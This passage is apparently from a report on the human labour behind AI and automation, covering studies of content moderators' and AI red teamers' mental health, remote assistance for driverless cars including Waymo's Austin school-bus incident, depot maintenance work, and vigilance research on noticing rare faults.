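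The study's largest difference, in interviewers' ratings of PTSD symptom severity, is also less impressive than it looks. Moderators averaged about 5 out of 80 and the comparison group 0.04, but interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Under the diagnostic manual they used, disturbing images on a screen count as a trauma only when viewing them is part of the job. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did, and that person scored 1. The 0.04 average is that one point divided by 26, so the other 25 people apparently counted as zero without being asked about symptoms. On the PTSD questionnaire, which both groups filled in, scores did not clearly differ.

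The study also included 166 moderators working for international contractors, mostly in Asia and Latin America. Of these, 25.9 per cent scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5 per cent above the cut-off for depression. Moderators who thought their workplace took well-being less seriously were more depressed in both the American and the international sample, while daily hours spent on distressing content made no clear difference.

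This doesn't contradict Spence and DeMarco as much as it seems to. They compared people who saw distressing content daily with people who seldom did, whereas most of Gauthier and colleagues' moderators probably saw it every day and typically spent about four hours or less on it. That narrower range of exposure would make it harder to detect any harm from the content.

### The TaskUs study

The outsourcer TaskUs has published more reassuring results. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 of its moderators who had access to a resilience programme. They attended sessions during paid shift time on skills such as calming the nervous system and changing their self-talk. Secondary trauma did not rise significantly. Among those with complete data, burnout rose by 1.16 points and satisfaction from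 helping others fell by 1.55, both on scales from 10 to 50.

All of the researchers worked for TaskUs. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell whether moderators would have been equally stable without the programme. TaskUs also screens applicants for resilience before hiring, so its moderators may cope better than most.

The study's surveys span 18 months, but the people with complete data were followed for only about 11 months on average. They had been in the job for about two months when they took their first survey. The study included only people who stayed long enough to answer a second survey, at five to ten months, so the results leave out anyone who quit in the first few months.

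Only 131 of the 311 participants have data at the third point, and they started with less burnout than the other 180. The averages for those 180 can be calculated from the published ones. At the first point, for example, their average was (311 × 17.50 − 131 × 16.85) / 180, or about 18.0.

| Average burnout | 0–3 months in the job | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 17.50 | 18.65 | 18.02 |
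| The 131 with all three surveys | 16.85 | 17.66 | 18.02 |
| The other 180 (calculated) | 18.0 | 19.4 | No data |

The average burnout score in the first row fell after the second survey only because the more burnt-out group was no longer included. Burnout among the 131 who remained had risen slightly. If the other 180 had stayed at 19.4, the average for everyone at the third survey would have been 18.8.

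Savio and colleagues don't know whether those 180 people left the company, ignored the third survey or had started too late to receive it. Missing late starters wouldn't distort the results, but losing burnt-out people would. Still, the missing people would have needed an average score of 26.6 to bring the whole group's average up to 23, where the moderate range begins. The study is therefore decent evidence that most screened, supported moderators who last several months don't deteriorate quickly. It gives little evidence about whether the programme is the reason.

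### African moderators and the Kenyan diagnoses

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst scores, in a survey of 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. They averaged 21.9 on CORE-10, compared with 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company, and 55 per cent scored in the two most severe bands.

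The percentages in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Spence and DeMarco's 24.4 per cent appears to include everyone who scored 15 or more, because their three bands cover the whole sample. The African figure counts only people who scored about 20 or more, so the gap would be wider if both studies used the same cut-off.

Recruitment probably explains some of the difference. Abdelkadir and colleagues advertised in online groups for moderators, and 62 per cent of the respondents had left the work. But the 44 people still moderating for TikTok averaged 17.2, well above the entertainment company's average. Two-thirds of all respondents said they had seen distressing content several times a day, while 29 per cent of the company's moderators saw it at least once a day.

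Former TikTok moderators scored 21.1, higher than current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting trauma. It may be, but people in the worst state are also more likely to leave, and losing a job is distressing. Former moderators who had found other work scored about 4 points lower than those who hadn't, a difference as large as the one between current and former moderators.

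In interviews with 15 of the moderators, many of the complaints were not about the content. Employers had brought people from abroad and then let their work permits expire, so these workers feared the police and couldn't travel home to see their families. One moderator described refreshing an empty queue because the software tracked how much of each hour people spent using it. Better image filters would not fix the expired permits or the time tracking.

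The best known evidence of harm comes from Kenya, where Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with PTSD and other conditions. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports in December 2024 in a case against Meta and its outsourcer Sama (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Kanyanya said in an affidavit that many were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *PTSD, depression and anxiety*).

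Reports differ on how many of the former Facebook moderators in Kenya had severe PTSD. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that the whole group was diagnosed with severe PTSD, generalised anxiety and major depression. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* also says that over 140 people had severe PTSD, but then says that 81 per cent had severe symptoms, which would be about 113 out of 140.

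A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but people who sue are not a random sample of moderators. Those with the worst symptoms have the most reason to join a case about psychological harm, and a diagnosis supports their claim. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that the migrant moderators were asking for 140 million shillings each. They had also lost their jobs in a foreign country, which could have caused or worsened depression. None of this means that the diagnoses are wrong, and more than 140 moderators at Sama were ill even if all the others were well.

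### People who test AI systems

Far less is known about the red teamers who test AI systems. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI in 2023, but only nine did any red teaming, and four of those nine also moderated content and labelled data. The survey asked about sleep and nightmares but used no clinical scale, so it can't show how many red teamers are ill.

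The red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, in stretches of an hour and a half. Most of the full group spent 30 to 40 hours a week, and people with longer hours slept worse, so red teaming looks like the easier job judged by hours alone.

Testers have to think up the harm themselves, which can be distressing. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk, then worked through what they had learned with their team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. They call this moral injury, meaning distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's values. Another tester preferred working from a prepared list of prompts because somebody else had come up with them.

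Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing the attacker, as red teamers do, carries risks that moderation does not. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, which were weaker when she communicated only by text. These brief reactions in a laboratory make the risk plausible but don't show that the work causes lasting disorders. Pendse and colleagues also note that red teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the task.

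Their case relies partly on a survey figure that must be wrong. They say Spence's earlier research found that 93.1 per cent of moderators had moderate to severe distress, but Spence and DeMarco give the figure as 34.6 per cent.

Distress might also make people worse at finding faults. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees warned that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" a worker's judgement. An African moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that road deaths on screen had come to seem funny and unreal. A tester who protects themselves in the same way may stop noticing when an answer is alarming. None of these studies tested this by comparing workers' mental health with the faults they caught.

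### Which protections work

Companies often let moderators blur images or turn them grey. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps by randomly assigning 309 people to judge 32 images in blurred, grey or unaltered form. Neither change improved mood or reduced anxiety or unwanted memories of the images. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and those who chose blurred or grey images did no better.

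An earlier trial with working moderators had more mixed results. Two weeks of grey images increased positive feelings, two weeks of blurred images reduced them, and neither affected negative feelings. Blurring may also reduce accuracy. One African moderator said that greyed-out areas made it easy to miss a violation.

Another popular tip is to imagine bulletproof glass between yourself and the screen. Pendse and colleagues include it among techniques red teamers could borrow from journalists. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, randomly assigned 202 people to do a similar moderation task with or without the imaginary glass, and found no benefit. Both teams mostly tested members of the public for less than an hour, so a small benefit over months of work remains possible. Showing moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks may backfire, since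 experienced moderators in one experiment reported more stress afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that workplace counselling helps. At Spence and DeMarco's company, moderators who used the well-being service had less secondary trauma but no less general distress, and 60.6 per cent of all respondents said the service made them feel valued or heard. Comparing users with non-users may understate the benefit, because people who feel worse have more reason to see a counsellor. *Content moderator coping strategies*, an earlier survey study, found no link between using such services and lower distress, but people who turned to colleagues for support were less distressed.

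Some moderators have said that their counselling was scarce or poorly done. One African moderator calculated that two therapists could together see at most 42 people a day, when more than 200 worked on the shift. Others said that the counsellors had no experience of trauma, or made them relive a terrible image by asking them to describe it in detail.

Nearly a third of the moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied had at least some concern about whether counselling was confidential. They were more distressed, had more secondary trauma and had lower well-being than those with no such concern. The concern could have contributed to these problems or resulted from them, since someone who is struggling has more to hide. Moderators interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues said that what they told counsellors had reached their managers, and some stopped talking openly as a result.

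Using outside counsellors who don't report to the employer would address that fear. Nobody has tested whether this improves moderators' health, but counselling is unlikely to work if people are afraid to speak. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with more people had fewer symptoms. This is a reason to let workers talk about how the job affects them, even where non-disclosure agreements cover its details.

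For AI testers, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic. These measures are sensible and cheap, but they too are untested in this group. The evidence for reducing daily exposure is stronger, at least for moderators. If daily exposure causes the step in distress that Spence and DeMarco found, rotating people so that nobody sees distressing material every day could reduce the total harm, even though more people would see some of it. If the step exists only because distressed people notice more distressing content, rotation would merely spread the exposure among more people. A company could test this by introducing rotation in a randomly chosen half of its teams six months before the rest.

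## Remote assistance and maintenance in service

Remote assistants mostly look at streets, so they probably face a smaller risk of trauma than content moderators do. But their answers can change what a car does within seconds. In early 2026 seven American companies described these jobs in letters to a US senator. Federal investigators published details of a case in which an assistant gave a wrong answer and a driverless car then passed a school bus that was picking up children.

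### How a request works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The exchange with the remote assistant, whom Waymo calls an agent, goes like this:

1. The car's software can't tell which lane the cones close. The car may stop, but it can also keep driving while it waits for help.
2. The car sends a question, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free agent who has the right training.
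3. The agent looks at live video from the outside cameras and at a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers. For harder problems, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The software checks the advice against what the sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

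Driverless lorries from Aurora, another American company, get help in much the same way. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that a lorry that gets no answer should still be able to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo told the same senator in a letter that agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

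Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a car is empty or dirty. Others go to Waymo's Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road, causing minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer who had to move a Waymo car took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage.

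Waymo compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't steer. Each description fits part of the job. An agent who says a back seat is dirty isn't driving in any sense, but one who tells a car where to go after a crash is making a decision a driver would normally make.

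### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

Agents see a car only when it sends a request, so the ratio doesn't mean that each agent watches 43 cars. The agent time available per ride is a better guide. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars give about 400,000 rides a week. That is at most 1.8 minutes of work per ride, so the cars must do most of the driving without help. But 1.8 minutes is enough for five answers of 20 seconds each, so the staffing figures can't show whether agents help on one ride in fifty or several times on every ride.

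A small pool of agents works well as long as cars request help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars sat in intersections while they requested assistance, InsideEVs reports. The requests piled up and stranded cars blocked major streets, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*. If 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help, 70 agents take about seven minutes to respond to them all, and the cars may need help again at the next dead traffic light. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told the senator that it makes fewer cars available for rides when its agents are too busy, which would also protect the agents from overload.

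The number of agents could rise or fall as fleets grow. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) cites reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000. At the February 2026 ratio of agents to cars, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. But if requests per car fell by 85 per cent, 70 would still be enough. Waymo says better software has already cut requests per mile, though it gives no figures.

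Motional, another robotaxi company, reports that about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 helped cars get past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6 per cent by 2026. These are shares of all sessions, so they don't show how far the total fell. Motional also uses the routes that agents approve as training data, to reduce the need for help. Its agents, like the labeller whose boxes train the labeller's replacement, are therefore helping to automate their own work, at least for common types of problem.

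### The Senate investigation

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, and his office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* on their answers. The table combines those answers with delay figures that some of the companies sent later. Delay here means the time data takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the agent, and excludes the agent's thinking time.

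| Company | Where agents work | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Hours and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not given |
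| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Shifts such as 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Zoox | United States | Not given (333 at worst) | "Regular breaks" |

None of the companies would say how often their agents intervene. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies measure this differently. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the raw number of requests was not relevant anyway, because the car resolves most of them on its own. That would be a good reason to publish instead how often an agent's answer changes the car's plan, which Markey had also asked for.

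Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It might, but a car that requests help at the slightest uncertainty could be safer than one that rarely requests it. To judge the system, the public would also need to know how often agents give wrong answers and how often the cars act on them. Markey asked the companies for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential, while Aurora repeated that its agents only give advice.

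An outside audit doesn't fill this gap. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, spent several days at one of Waymo's centres in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry guidelines. As Waymo describes it, the audit covered training and practices, and agents can still make mistakes when they follow good procedures.

### Delay and remote driving

Markey's office also criticises the variation in delays and the extra delay when agents work from the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo replies that the car handles emergencies itself and never waits for an agent before braking.

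Waymo has the better argument, at least about ordinary requests. An agent in the Philippines gets the picture a tenth of a second later than one in Arizona, but either may need several seconds to study it. If the car is stopped and the question is which lane is closed, the extra tenth of a second hardly matters. Slow connections could matter more when a scene is changing quickly, and May Mobility's worst delay was half a second.

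Delay matters much more when a person drives the vehicle remotely. Tesla lets its operators do this as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. Tesla did not give Markey its delay figures, but with Motional's delays, a car at 10 mph would travel about 1.7 metres between its camera filming a child stepping out and the brake command arriving, even if the operator reacted instantly.

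Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla formally classed one crash in its filings as a remote operator collision. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training. The other five companies say their agents cannot drive the vehicles at all.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required traffic in both directions to wait.

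An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three human drivers then went past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver had passed, the agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

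Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. These questions fit its criticism of overseas staff, but this agent was in Novi, Michigan. Waymo requires its agents to hold driving licences, so the agent probably had a US one. Outdated video is an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out after the agent had answered.

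Markey's third question, why the car followed bad advice, is much more important. All seven companies had said that their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion. Waymo gave the example of a car that waited before taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the agent says. But the car in Austin had requested help because its software was uncertain whether the law required it to wait. The software could check that the road ahead was clear, but it had no equally good way to check the agent's answer.

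It could still have given its own evidence more weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is 90 per cent sure that the bus's signals are on, and that agents answer this question wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After the agent says no, the probability that the signals are on is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

A one-in-six chance of passing a loading school bus is far too high, so the car should keep waiting. Passing the bus could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily would delay an empty car by only a minute. If a second agent, judging independently, also said no, the one-in-six chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent. But two agents looking at the same glare on the same video would not be independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

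The NTSB has not said why the agent answered no. It released a preliminary account on 3 March 2026, and the investigation was still open in November, with no final report or safety recommendations. Waymo's letter to Markey, dated five weeks after the incident, doesn't mention it. Waymo is a party to the investigation, which may have limited what it could say.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

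The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An agent might answer no because the vehicle looks like an ordinary bus, because its lights seem to be off or because the lights are hard to see. The car would receive the same "no" whether the agent was wrong, as in the first two cases, or just didn't know, as in the third.

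Other drivers may also have misled the agent into thinking that nobody needed to stop, since four cars had gone past by the time the answer came. Asking "Are any children getting on or off?" would have directed the agent's attention to the pavement, and "Should the car wait?" would have prompted the agent to consider the whole scene. Both questions take longer to answer, though, and Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. Agents therefore have some reason to answer only the question they are given and move on.

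Agents can answer narrow questions in seconds and Waymo can score the answers, which would be harder with free text. A sensible compromise would be to keep the short question and add buttons for "can't tell" and "something else is wrong". The NTSB doesn't say in its account whether the agent had any such option.

Waymo had blamed an agent before, when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024 after an incorrect prompt. In both cases the agent was supposed to be a safeguard when the software was uncertain, but introduced a new error. These errors have to be weighed against the times agents get stuck cars moving again, which the companies don't publish either.

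### Faults that never reach an agent

Waymo cars had already been passing school buses for another reason, and the agents were badly placed to notice it. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

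Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why more cars were passing school buses and found the cause. They had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. The recall report gives the software as the cause and doesn't mention remote assistance.

When a car's software is confident in a wrong conclusion, nothing prompts it to request help. Even if some of the cars had requested help, the pool system would have sent their requests to different agents. One agent might have seen one car behave oddly near a bus, but only someone comparing many journeys could have seen that the problem began with an update. School districts were better placed to notice the problem because their buses had cameras. Claims Journal reports that Austin's district documented 19 violations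 and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the road.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The Austin case in January came after the update and involved an agent's mistake. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so it isn't clear how many of the others involved agents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

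Agents could still provide useful warnings if companies collected them. If 30 agents in one week pressed a "something else is wrong" button while helping vehicles near school buses, an engineer could look for a common cause, and the agents wouldn't have to find it themselves. Aurora has part of such a system: employees can send safety concerns to a dedicated team, which tracks each report until it is resolved, and company policy forbids retaliation. The letter doesn't include how many reports agents have made or what changed as a result.

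### Shifts, pay and pressure

The letters describe long periods at a screen under close supervision. Aurora's 12-hour shifts alternate between three and four days a week, an average of 42 hours including breaks. Some people may like having half the week off, but quick judgement is harder in the last hours of a night shift. May Mobility's agents get 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of eight and a quarter hours. Lapses of attention are a risk in any job that involves waiting for rare events, so the difference in schedules could affect safety as well as comfort.

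Waymo's Philippine agents probably do a lot of night work, because noon in San Francisco is three or four in the morning in Manila. Waymo says agents can log out whenever they are tired and that it runs a wellness programme to assess mental health and cognitive overload. Its letter gives no results from those assessments.

Agents also have little freedom in how they work. May Mobility records their screens for the whole shift. Aurora limits "irrelevant conversation" in the room to prevent distraction, which is understandable but could make a 12-hour shift lonely. Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make a mistake and requires retraining before they can handle live requests again. This should stop them from repeating serious errors, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about mistakes nobody else has noticed, unless Waymo is more lenient with agents who report their own.

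Markey didn't ask about pay, and the companies didn't volunteer wage figures. Aurora's agents are employees who can receive bonuses and shares in the company. Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through vendors, which is closer to how data annotation is outsourced. The job helps some people enter the industry or stay in it. Aurora has retrained former test drivers as agents, and Motional employs a few people who can't get a driving licence because of a physical disability.

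### Robots with hidden operators

Some robots need a person nearby as well as support from a distance. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Operators in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots with smartphones and controllers, though the robots seemed to travel alone. In the morning the operators drove the robots by remote control to their waiting places. During deliveries they changed routes, adjusted speeds and fixed faults.

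The operators also had to stay out of sight, so they hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders and came out only if someone was struggling. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Unlike desk workers, the operators spend the day on their feet behind a machine. They also see the robot's whole journey, so they have a better chance than a pooled agent of noticing that it always gets stuck at the same kerb. But if the company wants the robot to look independent, it has less reason to publicise how often operators step in.

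The robots created extra work in shops too. Delivery riders come in to pick up food, but staff have to carry orders out to the robot and load them. If an order doesn't fit, they must split it and call another robot through an app. One worker who was alone at the counter said the app "vibrates and flashes nonstop". Loading counts as support work, unlike serving customers, because it would disappear if the robot stopped needing help. The shops may get no extra staff or pay for it.

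Cheon and Shin interviewed operators, people from 15 businesses and more than 30 others who regularly shared space with the robots. Their method is good at finding work the public doesn't see, but it can't show how common the strain is. Both districts were also government-backed test sites, where companies may use more operators than they would in a mature service.

### Repairing and cleaning the machines

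Hands-on maintenance sounds like a better job than labelling. The job of a technician who traces a fault and sees the machine work again scored far higher on the job characteristics formula, and hospital technicians who were allowed to fix a jammed pharmacy robot gained skill and status. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has answered fears about unemployment by pointing to such jobs, since people will still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs*).

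Some of this work requires skill. Aurora helped set up an apprenticeship in Dallas that teaches diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair, and leads to industry qualifications. Someone with that training could also repair ordinary lorries, so they would depend less on one company than a labeller who knows only a platform's instructions.

Other depot jobs offer much less. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed an anonymous worker employed by Transdev, a transport contractor, to handle robotaxis at Waymo's depots in San Francisco. Wilkins (2026), in *The People Maintaining Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Being Treated Horribly, Insider Claims*, summarises the worker's complaints: Transdev hired dozens of people at a time without interviews and trained them poorly, some colleagues secretly reported on others to management, and the job involved a lot of cleaning up human faeces.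 Neither Waymo nor Transdev commented on the interview.

This is one person's account, in a publication that calls Waymo's cars "job stealers on wheels", so it is weak evidence about how managers treat most depot staff. The description of the cleaning is easier to believe. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, points out that a driverless car has nobody on board to deter bad behaviour. A taxi driver can refuse a very drunk passenger, but a depot worker finds out what the passenger did only after the ride.

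Waymo also depends on gig workers to close car doors. Its Jaguar cars won't move if a passenger leaves a door slightly open, and they have no motor to close it. InsideEVs reports that Waymo pays people in Los Angeles $20 to $24 to shut the door. The operator of a towing firm told TechSpot that finding the car takes between ten minutes and an hour. At $22 a door, workers earn the equivalent of $132 an hour for a ten-minute search but only $22 for an hour's search, before fuel and truck costs, so they bear the risk of a long search. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) called the door problem "not too common". Cars with powered doors would remove the task.

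So the skill and autonomy come from particular tasks, and manual work doesn't guarantee either. A depot could give the same person some fault-finding as well as cleaning, or it could have a few technicians do all the diagnosis while everyone else washes cars. The second arrangement is probably cheaper to staff, because cleaners need less training.

Physical danger may also differ between jobs in the same building. Gihleb and colleagues found fewer injuries in American areas with more robots, but their result covers all the workers in those areas. A robot that lifts heavy boxes can prevent many back injuries while exposing repairers to new risks, since they have to go inside the safety barrier around it. The overall injury rate could therefore fall even if repair became more dangerous. Measuring the risk of each job would require separate figures for injuries per hour worked among repairers,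 cleaners and other staff, including those who work for contractors.

Depot workers can notice physical faults that remote agents never see. Someone who cleans 40 cars a night may find several with the same crack in a sensor cover or the same scrape along one side, which could point to a fault across the fleet. The worker in Reist's interview would have had to report it to Transdev, which would then have had to pass it on to Waymo.

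## Experiments on noticing rare faults

Depot workers and remote agents have to notice faults when most of what they look at is working properly. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines. The psychologists' experiments help explain why a careful reviewer may still miss a serious fault, and some suggest ways to arrange the work so that reviewers miss fewer.

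### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automated factory becomes, the more it may depend on its human operators. Engineers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch for failures and take over when one happens.

Bainbridge thought people would do both badly. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

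The skill needed to take over fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. An operator who has only watched for months may overshoot and correct, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them.

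Operators also need time to understand the situation. In manually controlled plants, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A Waymo agent has seconds to answer a question about a street they may never have seen.

Companies usually automate a decision because a computer makes it better than a person does, and then ask a person to check the computer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the person can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. A rater without a chemistry degree is in much the same position when reading a model's plan for a synthesis.

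Later evidence supports parts of this argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on pilots. When automation does most of the flying, pilots largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

The review also covers a 2025 study of 19 doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced growths, so the drop is only weak evidence that they lost skill.

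The loss may be greatest among people who never learned the skill. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would lack their experience. An annotator who has drawn thousands of boxes may see at once that the software's box cuts off a cyclist's wheel, but a recruit who only approves the software's boxes gets much less practice at deciding where a box should go.

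### Two hours at the clock

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the radar problem in the laboratory. People watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. The review *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

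Bainbridge overstated the problem a little. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories. Observers detected about 67 to 85 per cent of signals at the start and about 50 to 75 per cent at the end. Even at the low end, they still caught about half the signals, though that is too few for a reliable final check.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention made no difference. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. When people had several hundred practice trials to make a detection automatic, their performance stayed steady throughout the session. Such practice should help a moderator who looks for the same banned symbol every day, but people can't practise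 detecting a fault that has never occurred before.

The experiments closest to AI support work have people supervise a simulated automated car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether people doing this become worse at spotting hazards on the road. According to the radio station KTTZ, participants in this line of research have to tell vehicles that have stopped safely at junctions from those that stick out dangerously into their lane, because the automated car can't.

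Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018) reports that participants detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and tended to react more slowly. Auto Dealer Today's *Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports that in a follow-up study, the ability to respond to hazards fell by as much as 21 per cent after 40 minutes. The tiredness caused by any long drive may not fully explain these declines, since *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) found a steeper decline when the car drove itself than when people drove manually.

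Simulators leave out much of what keeps a real driver alert, including the danger. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed the field and found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in driving studies. The results apply best to people who watch continuously, such as a safety driver in a test car. A remote assistant who gets an alert with each request doesn't have to notice when help is needed. A rater has to respond to every item, so the main difficulty is that nearly all of them are fine.

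### When there is little to find

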